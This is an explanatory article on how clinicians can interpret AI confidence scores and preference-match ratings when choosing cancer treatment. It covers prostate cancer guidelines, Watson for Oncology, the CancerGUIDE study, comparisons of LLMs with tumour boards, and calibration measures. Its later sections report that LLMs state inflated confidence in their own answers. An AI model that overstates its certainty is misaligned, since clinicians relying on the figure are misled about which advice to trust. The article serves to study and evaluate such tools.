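# How to weigh AI confidence scores and patient preferences when choosing cancer treatment

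## The treatment decision and the tools that advise on it

AI decision-support tools in oncology advise clinicians on treatment and leave the decision to people. Some compare the case with clinical guidelines, some estimate what will happen to the patient, and some record what the patient wants. Many display a number beside their advice, often a percentage, to indicate how far the clinician can rely on it. The clinician must decide how much weight to give that number relative to clinical judgement and the patient's priorities.

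A hypothetical patient has a common problem. He is 66 and in good health, and a biopsy has found cancer that has not spread beyond his prostate. His level of PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer) is 8 ng/mL. The pathologist has placed the tumour in Grade Group 3, on a scale where 5 is the most aggressive. Surgery to remove the prostate and radiotherapy with some months of hormone treatment (drugs that suppress testosterone) are both standard treatments for him. In clinic, his urologist opens the hospital's decision-support tool, which ranks surgery first and radiotherapy plus hormone treatment second. Surgery is labelled "Confidence: 92%" and "Preference match: high".

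The urologist can see from this screen that the software rates both options as suitable and ranks surgery first. The screen does not show what the percentage measures. It could be the chance that a panel of specialists would also pick surgery, the chance that the man is alive in ten years, or some internal measure of the software's certainty. The urologist also cannot tell whether the figure has been accurate for men like this one, or how far surgery leads. Nobody in the clinic has yet asked the man what he cares about, so the "preference match" must rest on something else, perhaps a form he filled in, a note in his record, or an assumption about what men of his age want.

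### How clinicians choose a treatment

The treatment decision starts with staging, which means finding out how far the cancer has spread. Clinicians combine the stage with other signs of how aggressive the tumour is. For prostate cancer, AUA/ASTRO's *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2026), the joint guideline of the American societies for urology and radiation oncology, tells clinicians to use four findings to place a patient in a low-, intermediate- or high-risk group: the extent of the tumour on rectal examination, the PSA level, the Grade Group, and the amount of cancer in the biopsy samples. Grade Group 3 puts a man in the "unfavourable" part of the intermediate group, and the guideline then calls for scans to look for spread before anyone chooses a treatment.

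Maurie Markman, an oncologist at City of Hope in California, says in a Medscape article carried by Boston 25 News that twenty years ago treatment depended mainly on cancer type and stage, whereas physicians now also have to consider genetic and molecular findings. Medscape runs an AI search tool for clinicians, so it has an interest here, but the growth in what oncologists must know is one reason hospitals buy such tools.

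Once the risk group is known, the clinician consults the guidelines. The American Urological Association (2026) released the latest amendment to the prostate guideline in April. For men with unfavourable intermediate-risk or high-risk disease and more than ten years of life expectancy, AUA/ASTRO advise clinicians to offer a choice between surgery and radiotherapy plus hormone treatment. The panel labels this a strong recommendation and gives the evidence its top grade. The recommendation is to offer the choice, and it does not rank either treatment above the other, so a tool that puts one first has either drawn on something beyond the guideline or broken a tie.

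Guidelines also differ from each other. *Potential gains from radical treatment of men with prostate cancer*, a study of how life expectancy affects treatment decisions, describes three. European guidelines recommend treatment aimed at cure for men with high-risk disease who can expect to live more than ten years. The guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, use a threshold of five years. In Sweden, a multidisciplinary conference considers the cases of men with very high-risk disease and a life expectancy of more than five years. Calling software's advice "in line with guidelines" therefore means little unless one knows which guideline and edition the software uses.

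English-speaking hospitals use the term "tumour board" for the meeting where specialists agree on a recommendation for each cancer patient. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists look at the same scans and slides and decide which options are medically sound. The patient is usually absent, so the specialists learn of the patient's priorities only if somebody brings them up. Most patients first hear the recommendation at the consultation that follows.

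That consultation is the place for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's values. AUA/ASTRO adopt a five-step version from a US government health agency. The clinician

1. seeks the patient's participation,
2. helps him explore and compare the options,
3. assesses his values and preferences,
4. reaches a decision with him, and
5. evaluates that decision afterwards.

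Under the guideline, clinicians should also give each patient an individual estimate of the risk that the cancer will return after treatment. They should record his urinary, bowel and sexual function before treatment, because this is among the best predictors of his function afterward. Shared decision-making does not require the patient to take the lead. Some patients prefer to leave the choice to their doctor, and the clinician has to find out whether a patient does.

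### When the choice depends on the patient

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically acceptable options that depends on how the patient values their benefits and harms. AUA/ASTRO use this term for localised prostate cancer. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, publishes figures for these consultations that show why. The figures come from ProtecT, a large British trial that randomly assigned men to surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance (regular monitoring with treatment held in reserve).

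| Out of 100 men offered each option | Active surveillance | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not died of prostate cancer at 10 years | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Signs of disease progression at 10 years | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| Distant metastases at 10 years | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate to severe urinary incontinence at 6 months | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| The same at 6 years | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Moderate or severe erectile problems at 6 months | 29 | 66 | 48 |
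| The same at 6 years | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| Moderate to severe effect of bowel habits on quality of life at 6 months | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| The same at 6 years | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Surgery and radiotherapy control the cancer equally well, but their side effects differ. Surgery causes more incontinence and erectile problems, while radiotherapy causes more bowel trouble in the first months. The hormone drugs given with radiotherapy in a case like this one can also cause hot flushes, fatigue, cognitive changes and sexual dysfunction. Two men with the same evidence can reasonably choose differently if one dreads incontinence and the other dreads months of fatigue.

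About two-thirds of the men in ProtecT had low-risk cancer, according to AUA/ASTRO, so the 66-year-old's risk of progression is probably higher than the table shows. NICE also describes the evidence on sexual function as limited.

Absolute benefit is the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of an outcome with a treatment and without it. In the same figures, immediate surgery or radiotherapy cuts the chance of progression over ten years from 21 in 100 to 8 in 100, an absolute benefit of 13 points. This is also a 62% relative reduction, which sounds far larger. For deaths from prostate cancer, the difference is about one point, which NICE does not regard as a real difference between the groups.

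A similar question arises with chemotherapy after breast surgery, which is given to kill cancer cells that may have escaped the tumour before it was removed. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 in 100 women with a certain type of early breast cancer would relapse within ten years on hormone tablets alone, and that adding chemotherapy lowers this to 12. The absolute benefit is three percentage points. Out of 100 women who accept chemotherapy, 85 would have stayed free of cancer without it, 12 relapse despite it, and three avoid a relapse because of it. Nobody can tell in advance who the three will be, and all 100 risk hair loss, infection, early menopause and lasting numbness in the hands or feet. Some women will accept those risks for any reduction in the chance of relapse, while others will decide that three points are too few, and their oncologists have no medical ground for overruling them.

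Many cancer decisions are less open than this. For low-risk prostate cancer, AUA/ASTRO tell clinicians to recommend active surveillance as the preferred option, but accept that a well-informed man may still choose treatment. For high-risk disease, they rule out ablation, which destroys the tumour in place, except in a clinical trial. A patient's wish for ablation would not make it an acceptable option. A good tool would have to distinguish such cases from those in which treatments should not be ranked until the patient has said what matters to them.

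### Three kinds of tool

**Matching a case to guidelines.** This software takes the facts of a case, finds the part of a guideline that covers them, and returns the options listed there. IBM's Watson for Oncology was an early, much-publicised attempt to recommend treatments by computer. Most newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, to read a case summary and write a treatment recommendation.

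Some of these tools don't make recommendations. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) built its Guidelines Assistant with Google Cloud. According to the magazine Cancerworld, users can query ASCO's guideline library and receive answers with citations. The tool directs the reader to the right passage, and then, as one speaker says in The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology Rooted in Human Centered Care*, "you consider its applicability to your situation".

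OpenEvidence, a commercial medical search engine, draws on NCCN and ASCO guidelines. In September 2026 it announced plans to add OncoKB, the precision-oncology knowledge base of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, has given its clinicians a version that combines published evidence with information from the patient's record (Cedars-Sinai, 2026).

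Researchers are also testing LLMs that recommend a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) covers one such system for blood cancers. The study measured concordance, the share of cases in which a tool chooses the same treatment as a reference, here a tumour board.

Doctors have long predicted outcomes with nomograms, which are charts or formulas that turn a few clinical findings into a risk. Newer software also uses images and tissue. ArteraAI Prostate analyses digital pictures of the biopsy slide. According to its maker, Artera, its outputs include the ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in August 2025, according to Urology Times' *FDA grants de novo authorization to ArteraAI Prostate* (2025). For lung cancer, research groups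 are developing tools that use biopsy slides or the shape of blood vessels on CT scans to predict who will respond to immunotherapy. Cancerworld says these tools are still at the research stage and clinicians do not yet rely on them.

Such tools give two types of result that are easy to confuse. A prognostic result indicates how the disease is likely to progress, while a predictive result indicates which patients benefit from a given treatment. For example, two men might each have a 20% risk of metastasis after radiotherapy alone, but hormone drugs would lower it to 10% in the first man and 19% in the second. A purely prognostic test could not distinguish between them, although only the first has much reason to put up with the drugs.

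To show that a test is predictive, researchers need to compare treated and untreated patients within each group the test defines, preferably in a randomised trial, so that any difference in outcome comes from the treatment rather than from which patients received it. ArteraAI, as the company also calls itself, claims that its laboratory test gives both prognostic and predictive results. The predictive result is about whether a man on radiotherapy will benefit from added hormone treatment. The authorisation that Urology Times describes is for prognosis.

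A prognostic result still matters for treatment, because the same proportional reduction in risk helps a higher-risk patient more. If a drug prevents a quarter of recurrences, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and an 8% risk by two. This assumes that the drug has the same proportional effect in both patients, which is what a predictive test would examine.

**Eliciting or recording preferences.** In *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models*, Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues (2025) found 45 published applications that use an individual's preferences in a computation, nine of them for cancer. Twenty of the 45 were decision aids, interactive programs that explain the options and help patients compare them. Another 19 were models built mainly to calculate, and six were decision-support systems.

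In a typical design, the patient says how much each feature of a treatment matters, and the tool rates every option on those features and combines the two into a total. One tool in the review does this for multiple sclerosis drugs, with effectiveness, safety and ease of use among the features. A preference match score is a tool's rating of how well an option fits the preferences it has recorded or assumed. Fusiak and colleagues found that developers did not agree on what a preference is. Some treated it as a number placed on a state of health, others as a trade-off between risks and benefits, and others as the fit between a decision and the patient's wider values. Two products that both display "match: high" could therefore be measuring different things.

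These functions increasingly appear together on one screen. The Mayo Clinic's business arm has launched a chatbot that answers clinical questions and gives access to 22 clinical calculators, some of them for oncology, according to TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*. Yonsei Cancer Center in South Korea uses a dashboard that gathers more than 800 items of data on each patient, according to Cancerworld. This is convenient, but a percentage on such a screen could have come from any of several components.

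### Outcome probability and confidence score

An outcome probability is the predicted chance that something happens to the patient, such as recurrence within ten years. A confidence score is a number or category that a tool attaches to its output to indicate how likely that output is to be correct. Both can appear as percentages, and one can be high while the other is low. For a woman with advanced cancer, a tool might give 95% confidence that a certain drug is the guideline's choice, while the chance that the drug shrinks her tumour is 30%. Both figures could be sound, because a guideline can recommend a drug that shrinks tumours in only a minority of patients.

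The 66-year-old's urologist has to find out what the 92% measures before repeating it to him. It might be the probability of an outcome, such as being free of metastases ten years after surgery, and he would need the same figure for radiotherapy to use it. If it is a confidence score, it describes the software's ranking and gives him no information about his chance of cure or of incontinence.

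## What a confidence score measures

The meaning of a confidence score depends on what the tool's developers counted as a right answer. For the 66-year-old, that might be an answer the guideline lists, one a panel of specialists would pick, or one the software returns every time.

### How tools produce a score

The simplest score is a category that the tool assigns to each treatment, such as "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended". A guideline committee or the hospital that trained the software usually decides what goes into each category, and an option counts as right if that body prefers it. A clinician cannot tell from the category how often "recommended" options prove right.

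A developer can also have an LLM state a percentage for its own answer. The LLM produces "92%" the same way it produces the word "surgery", by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Unless the developers have added a separate step, the figure is not calculated from how often past answers were correct, and it is often too high.

Stated percentages are easier to judge when a definite answer arrives later. Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues, in *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026), gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the details of 844 patients with early breast cancer. They asked it to predict the result of Oncotype DX, a genomic test on the tumour that helps doctors decide on chemotherapy, and to give a percentage for each range of scores. In the larger of their two groups, GPT-4o predicted a low score for 277 postmenopausal patients, and 240 of them had one. It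 predicted a high score for 141, and only 61 had one. Its low predictions were thus much more reliable than its high ones. No laboratory result can show whether a treatment recommendation was right, so developers need some other standard for those.

Some confidence scores measure agreement across repeated runs. LLMs usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same case summary can produce different advice each time. Software can run a case ten times and report the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so a score of 90% means that nine runs agreed. The score measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong advice every time because it misreads the tumour's stage will score 100%.

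At a German hospital, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues ran 30 cases through GPT-5.4 Thinking three times each for German, European and American guidelines (*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, 2026). All three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guideline. They used a majority vote for their main results, and they warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a reasonable minority option that a real tumour board would have discussed.

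Software can also compare the answers of several models. This catches mistakes that only one of them makes, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

A more elaborate method adds a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. Developers collect past recommendations that experts have marked as right or wrong, then train the second model to tell the two groups apart using signals such as how consistently the first model gives the same answer across runs. The second model then estimates the probability that the experts would approve a new recommendation. This is close to what most clinicians would assume a percentage means, but the estimate depends on who the experts were and what they were marking.

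Some tools give a range or a list instead of a single figure. Suppose software puts a man's ten-year risk of metastasis at 8%, with an interval from 5% to 12%. The interval usually describes uncertainty about the average risk among men like him, and it cannot show whether his own cancer will spread. For treatment choices, developers can use cases with known reference answers to find how far down the tool's ranking a list must go to include the reference answer 90% of the time. They then apply the same cut-off to new patients. A list is right if it includes the reference answer, and a longer list signals more doubt. For the 66-year-old, such a tool might list both surgery and radiotherapy plus hormone treatment, which is closer to the guideline than showing only one of them with a score of 92%.

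### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by confidence for clinicians well before LLMs reached the clinic. According to OncLive, an oncology news outlet, IBM began work in 2013 with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a related tool called Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson put $62 million into the project and cancelled it in 2016. A University of Texas audit found that the tool could not connect to the hospital's new record system, which left oncologists referring to outdated drug protocols and trial data. The tool's advice could therefore conflict with the latest evidence. IBM acknowledged in the audit report that the tool "was not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

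Meanwhile, oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York were training the product that became Watson for Oncology. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, describe how this worked for breast cancer. (Some of the co-authors worked for IBM.) The hospital's experts reviewed and scored Watson's options for more than 550 test cases, and the developers fed the scores back into the system. Watson then sorted treatments into three groups:

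- "recommended", the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred;
- "for consideration", alternatives with evidence behind them;
- "not recommended", treatments that might be unacceptable.

A doctor in Bangkok who saw a treatment in the top group was therefore learning what specialists at one New York hospital would favour.

Hospitals in several countries measured how often Watson's options matched their own decisions, and McNamara and colleagues summarise the results. At a tumour board in India, agreement was 93% for breast cancer and 81% for colon cancer. A Thai review found 76% for breast and 91% for lung, and Chinese studies found 79% for breast and 97% for lung. Many of the disagreements had local causes, such as regional guidelines in Thailand, cost in China, and reimbursement rules and patients' age in Korea, so a treatment that suits a patient in New York could be unaffordable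 for one in China.

McNamara and colleagues showed the records of 88 postmenopausal women to three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey, who made 223 treatment choices without seeing Watson's options. The specialists chose a treatment Watson labelled "recommended" 78.5% of the time, one labelled "for consideration" 9.4% of the time, and one Watson advised against 12.1% of the time. Seven of the 88 cases produced most of the disagreement. For an 85-year-old with cancer in five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy. For a 77-year-old with a small tumour and clear nodes, Watson recommended chemotherapy and two specialists chose hormone treatment. The specialist who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose "recommended" treatments most often, 84% of the time compared with 75% for her colleagues. With only three doctors, that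 gap could be chance, but it is consistent with Watson's ranking reflecting that hospital's habits.

McNamara and colleagues also tested doctors who did not normally treat breast cancer. Without Watson's help, these doctors chose a treatment that Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration" in 75.5% of cases. After seeing Watson's options, they did so in 95.3%. The study presents this as better decision-making, but any switch towards Watson's own list counted as an improvement, whether or not it was better for the patient.

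In a more careful study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, a panel of experienced oncologists reviewed 313 pairs of treatments without knowing where each treatment had come from. Each pair consisted of Watson's option and the one that clinicians at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand had chosen for the same patient. In 187 pairs, the two were identical or equally acceptable. In another 32, both were acceptable but the panel preferred one, choosing Watson's option 18 times and the clinicians' 14 times. The panel rejected one or both treatments in the remaining 94 pairs (30%).

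Hiding the source of each recommendation prevented the panel from favouring a famous machine or their own colleagues, which makes this stronger evidence than a simple count of matches. But the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices, so the study still measured fit with local custom.

IBM also pointed to changed decisions as evidence of Watson's value. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a tumour board reviewed 1,000 patients and changed its decision in 13.6% of cases after seeing Watson's information, according to OncLive. More than half of the changes followed newer evidence that Watson supplied. Shridar Ganesan, an oncologist at Rutgers Cancer Institute of New Jersey, told OncLive it was unclear whether the changes were for the better. To find out, researchers would have had to follow the patients and compare their survival, side effects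 and quality of life with those of similar patients treated without Watson, ideally in a randomised trial.

Concordance studies check whether the software chose the same treatment as the doctors, but not how the patient fared afterward. The software and the doctors can agree because they share a mistaken belief, which leaves the patient no better off. When they disagree, the software's choice counts as an error even if it was the better one.

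### CancerGUIDE

Researchers at Microsoft and Stanford have tried to attach a probability to each recommendation an LLM makes. In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), they converted the NCCN guideline for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, into a decision tree. Each branch point depends on a clinical fact, and the paths end in treatment recommendations.

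Twelve board-certified oncologists and one fellow in training read the real notes of 121 patients and traced each patient's path through the tree, taking 46.5 minutes per case on average. An LLM's answer counted as right if its path ended at the same point as the physician's. The cases covered 48 final recommendations, so an LLM was unlikely to guess the right one by chance.

The researchers tested six models, one of them (GPT-5) at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 at medium effort and OpenAI's o3 had the highest treatment match score, 0.364, or 44 of the 121 cases. Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, scored 0.112. Many errors involved tumour staging or recognising that a patient's past care had not followed the guideline.

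Two physicians annotated the same notes in 11 cases and agreed in seven (64%). Two of the four disagreements were about whether past care had complied with the guideline. The researchers left those cases out of the benchmark, which raises the agreement to seven of nine. The other two came from an assumption about the patient's history and a staging mistake. Unell and colleagues treat the physicians' agreement as a realistic upper limit for an LLM, but 11 cases are too few to fix that limit, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Still, the physicians did disagree, so a score that predicts a match with one of them may be low because another oncologist would have followed a different path through the guideline.

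To produce the confidence score, the researchers ran each model ten times on every case. They recorded how often its answers agreed with each other and how many of the other models chose the same path. They then used logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several measurements into a probability, to estimate how likely the recommendation was to match the physician's. They fitted the formula on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

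Agreement across models was the most useful signal. The usefulness of agreement between repeated runs of the same model depended on the model. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.935 for GPT-5 at medium effort and 0.129 for DeepSeek-R1, so nine matching runs out of ten are much stronger evidence of a correct answer from GPT-5 than from DeepSeek-R1.

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct recommendations above incorrect ones. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The confidence score's average AUROC was 0.804, which means that a randomly chosen correct recommendation scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 80% of the time. A clinic could use such a score to decide which recommendations to check first.

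A tool can have a perfect AUROC even if its percentages are inaccurate. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 50 right and 50 wrong, and scores each right one at 97% and each wrong one at 93%. Every right recommendation ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet the average score is 95% and half the recommendations are wrong, so the tool is poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated tool, about 80% of the outputs scored at 80% are right.

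Unell and colleagues call their scores calibrated, but they support this with the AUROC, which measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Their fitting method also tends to push the probabilities up, because it gave right answers as a group the same weight as wrong answers, although only about 31% of the answers were right. Without a later correction, a recommendation with an average chance of being right, about 31%, would get a score near 50%.

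The weakest model also raised the average AUROC. Individual models scored from 0.703 to 0.981, and the highest score belonged to Llama 3.3, which was right in only 11% of cases. A tool can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still give bad advice most of the time. Unell and colleagues explain that Llama's poor performance made the sorting task artificially easy. When almost everything is wrong, the few right answers can stand out clearly. A test set with 30% of the patients would contain about 36 people, and Llama would have been right for only about four of them. If 0.804 is a plain average over the eight set-ups, leaving Llama out lowers it to about 0.78.

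*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine newer models in May 2026 on NCCN guideline questions and published colorectal cancer cases, and reported a collective failure rate of 42%. The paper acknowledges that strict marking may explain part of that figure. Tasks that required a model to move between pathways of the guideline were disproportionately hard. The cases and marking differ from CancerGUIDE's, so the two results do not show how much LLMs have improved.

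### LLMs compared with tumour boards

Most research on LLMs in cancer treatment measures how often they agree with past tumour-board decisions. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 such studies and related ones, covering 3,845 cases. They found agreement of up to 94% for standard breast cancer treatment and 93% for prostate cancer. Agreement was 12.9% for invasive procedures in kidney cancer and ranged from 20% to 60% in complex sarcomas (rare cancers of bone and soft tissue). They describe a "complexity gradient", in which agreement falls as cases become more complex, but caution that the studies used different models, prompts and measures. Their search ended in November 2025, so most of the models are now old.

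Studies with 2026 models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on written summaries of 86 patients from a surgical centre in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. The study compared the model's eight decisions for each patient with those of the hospital's specialists.

| Decision | Agreement between GPT-5.5 and the specialists |
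|---|---|
| Endocrine (hormone) therapy | 100% |
| Radiotherapy | 100% |
| Targeted therapy or immunotherapy | 100% |
| Surgery to the armpit lymph nodes | 93.0% |
| Removing the breast or conserving it | 87.2% |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 83.7% |
| Oncoplastic surgery (reshaping the breast) | 82.6% |
| Breast reconstruction | 80.2% |

Overall agreement was 90.8%, but the three perfect results are partly circular. For drugs and radiotherapy, the researchers set the reference answer from international guidelines, and the coordinating surgeon confirmed it. The researchers had also told GPT-5.5 to follow international guidelines, so agreement here means that the model and the researchers interpreted similar documents in the same way. Without these three decisions, overall agreement falls to about 85%.

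Agreement on chemotherapy before surgery was only 83.7%, even though the summaries stated whether the patient had already received it, which could have revealed the answer.

For surgery, the reference was the operation each patient had. Surgeons base that choice on the scans, the shape of the breast, their own skills and what the patient wants. GPT-5.5 received facts such as age, tumour size and receptor status, but nothing about the patient's wishes. Decisions about reconstruction depend on the patient's preferences, so some of the disagreement there probably reflects missing information. Dindelegan and colleagues accept that a recommendation that differs from the specialists' choice may still be clinically appropriate.

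The tumour board often departs from the guideline. In the German study of gastrointestinal cancer, Krollmann and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and the hospital's board with German guidelines on treatment after surgery. Each fully matched the guideline in 21 of 30 cases, and in 17 cases both did. The model matched in all ten patients with stage I disease, five of the ten with stage II, and neither of the two with stage IV.

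Answers matched the reference in five out of ten colorectal cancer cases, compared with eight out of ten for both pancreatic and gastric cancer. Krollmann and colleagues attribute this to the guideline, which often allows either chemotherapy or surveillance after colorectal surgery. When two answers are acceptable, the study counts a model's choice as an error if the reference names the other one.

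How often an AI model agrees with a tumour board can depend as much on the model as on the type of cancer. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For bile duct cancers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the tumour board in 80% of cases and Claude in 56%. For hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, the figures were 66% and 38%.

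Much of the gap arose because Claude was more cautious, recommending further tests before treatment in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, compared with five for GPT-5.4 and three for the board. Asking for more tests was sometimes reasonable, since 19 of the 50 patients had no tissue sample confirming the diagnosis, but it counted as disagreement unless the board had asked for tests too. Palzer and colleagues also ran each case only once, with the models' reasoning features off and all cases in one continuous chat, so other settings might produce a different gap.

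### What agreement can and cannot establish

Raw agreement looks better than it is when there are few options to choose from. Before the Oncotype DX result was known, Buonaiuto and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of clinicians on a single question, whether to add chemotherapy to hormone treatment. In the larger group they agreed in 68% of cases. The clinicians recommended chemotherapy for 58% of patients and GPT-4o for 38%. Two parties choosing at random at those rates would agree 48% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic in these studies, corrects for this:

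kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.68 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Once the test result was available, agreement rose to 93% and kappa to 0.81. The clinicians kept their original recommendation in only 56% of cases, and the share of patients for whom they advised chemotherapy fell from 58% to 24%. The pre-test analysis had therefore compared GPT-4o's recommendations with ones that the clinicians often later changed. A tool trained to predict those early recommendations could have had high, well-calibrated confidence scores, but it would have steered many patients towards chemotherapy that their doctors later decided against.

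Palzer and colleagues looked at what happened after some of the disagreements. In four bile duct cases, the board recommended surgery and GPT-5.4 did not. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two of these patients, who had no serious complications and were still alive at follow-up. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the cancer, and both patients later died. Four patients are far too few to show whether the board or the model judged better. But a concordance rate counts all four cases as the same error by the model, despite their different outcomes, so it is of little use for judging how patients fare.

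A confidence score built on any of these standards has the same limits as the standard. Unell and colleagues chose not to use the treatments patients actually received as their reference, because real decisions also reflect patient preferences, drug availability and the doctor's experience. That was sensible for a test of guideline knowledge, but it means a high score from their method indicates only that an option fits the guideline, not that it is the best one for a particular patient. They suggest that clinicians use the recommendation as a baseline and depart from it when the patient's situation calls for it.

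Suppose the tool in the prostate clinic was trained on past tumour-board decisions, and the board chose surgery for 92 of every 100 men with similar findings. A score of 92% would then be accurate. The urologist would know what his colleagues usually recommend, but he would still have to ask whether the patient would rather risk incontinence or take hormone drugs for several months.

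## Checking whether the score is reliable for patients like this one

Suppose the vendor tells the urologist that the 92% is the estimated chance that a panel of specialists would accept the tool's first choice. He can test that claim by checking whether a panel would accept the first choice for about 92 of every 100 men who get this score. He needs to know whether this holds at his hospital and for healthy men in their sixties with Grade Group 3 cancer, because a figure can be accurate on average but wrong for one kind of patient.

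### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A reliability table compares the AI's stated confidence with results. Testers group past recommendations by confidence score and count how many in each group the reviewers accepted. The numbers below are invented and cover 200 recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
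| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 85% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 25 points |
| 75% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 45 points |
| 65% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 55 points |

This tool ranks its recommendations fairly well. Reviewers accepted a smaller share at each step down the table, and the AUROC is 0.79. But its confidence scores are too high at every level. They average 86.5%, while reviewers accepted only 63% of the recommendations. Reviewers rejected seven in ten of the recommendations scored at 75%, so a clinician would be wrong to read that score as "probably right".

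Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |share accepted − average stated confidence|

For this table, the ECE is (100 × 10 + 50 × 25 + 30 × 45 + 20 × 55) / 200 = 23.5 points, usually written as 0.235. A perfectly calibrated tool has an ECE of 0. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so a tool whose scores are too low can have the same ECE as one whose scores are too high. It also ignores ranking. A tool that gave all 200 recommendations a score of 63% would have an ECE of 0, but its scores would not help anyone tell the good recommendations from the bad ones.

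The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 if reviewers accept and 0 if they reject

A lower Brier score is better. A recommendation scored at 95% adds 0.0025 to the total if reviewers accept it and 0.9025 if they reject it, so confident mistakes raise the total most. The tool in the table has a Brier score of 0.246, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by showing 50% for every patient. Showing 63% for every patient would give 0.233, so by this measure the tool does worse than a constant score, even though it ranks recommendations well.

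The vendor can correct this by relabelling the scores, so that 95% becomes 85%, 85% becomes 60%, and so on. This lowers the Brier score to 0.164 but leaves the AUROC at 0.79, because the ranking of patients has not changed. The new labels are accurate for the 200 patients in the table but will stay accurate only while later patients resemble them.

### How well LLMs state their own confidence

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarizes the literature and concludes that a medical model's reported confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which raises accuracy but inflates confidence. Results from individual studies are more mixed and depend heavily on the model and the difficulty of the question.

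*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 LLMs, with the analysis plan filed in advance. The models answered six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. On average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on how difficult the task was. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They also estimated the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, the average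 estimate rose to 81% and the true chance to 92%. Confidence increased as the task got easier, but much less than accuracy did, which also happens with people.

None of these questions concerned cancer, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. If the same pattern holds for cancer and newer models, overconfidence would be greatest in complex cases, where LLMs agree with tumour boards less often and clinicians most want advice.

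Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better. On the life-expectancy task, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for these models and 0.48 for the other models. The other models' stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers on that task, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

Newer models still vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of general question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence score of 90–100%. With clean inputs, the 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A score that is nearly always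 above 90% does little to help a clinic decide what to check, whatever its average accuracy.

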